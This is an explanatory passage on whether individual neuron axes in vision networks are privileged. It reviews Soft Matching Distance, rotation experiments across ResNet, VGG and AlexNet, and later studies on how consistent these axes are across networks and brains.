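If the neuron axes matter, networks trained separately should develop similar neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) tests this by pairing the neurons of two networks to maximise the average correlation between partners. If the networks differ in size, the method can split a neuron's match among several partners.

Suppose two networks have the same two neurons, one for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, whose activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. If we match each neuron to its closest counterpart in the other network and average the correlations, the score is 1, whatever order the neurons come in. Rotating one network's activations by 45 degrees turns its neurons into equal mixtures of the two, and the score drops to 0.71. Common similarity measures that ignore rotation would still give a perfect score.

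Khosla and Williams gradually rotated the activations of one trained network and compared them with those of another. The similarity score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This held for ResNet-20 networks with different starting weights, for ResNet-20 compared with VGG-16, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Single neurons therefore match across networks better than random mixtures of neurons do, although they are far from identical. Khosla and Williams also rotated the first-layer filters of an AlexNet, and the resulting mixtures showed hardly any trace of edge detectors.

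Later work reports similar results. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews larger comparisons of vision networks and reports that matches between single neurons are meaningfully above chance. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in a conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, that axes are consistent across networks with different designs and training goals, and between networks and brains. They also report practical advantages, including fewer active neurons.

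It is less certain that a network needs these particular axes. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, rewarding some for matching a reference network's neurons and others for differing from them. The matching networks were more accurate for every layer tested, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. But the matching score also depends on what information a layer contains, so the second group may have been less accurate because training pushed them away from useful information, regardless of their axes.

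In an experiment reported in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), researchers randomly rotated a layer and trained the later layers to adapt. They concluded that the axes matter, but that no particular set of them is needed to reach the same accuracy. A neuron that recurs across networks also doesn't have to represent only one thing. Khosla and Williams note that nobody has been able to identify a meaning for most neurons in hidden layers, although networks still depend on them.
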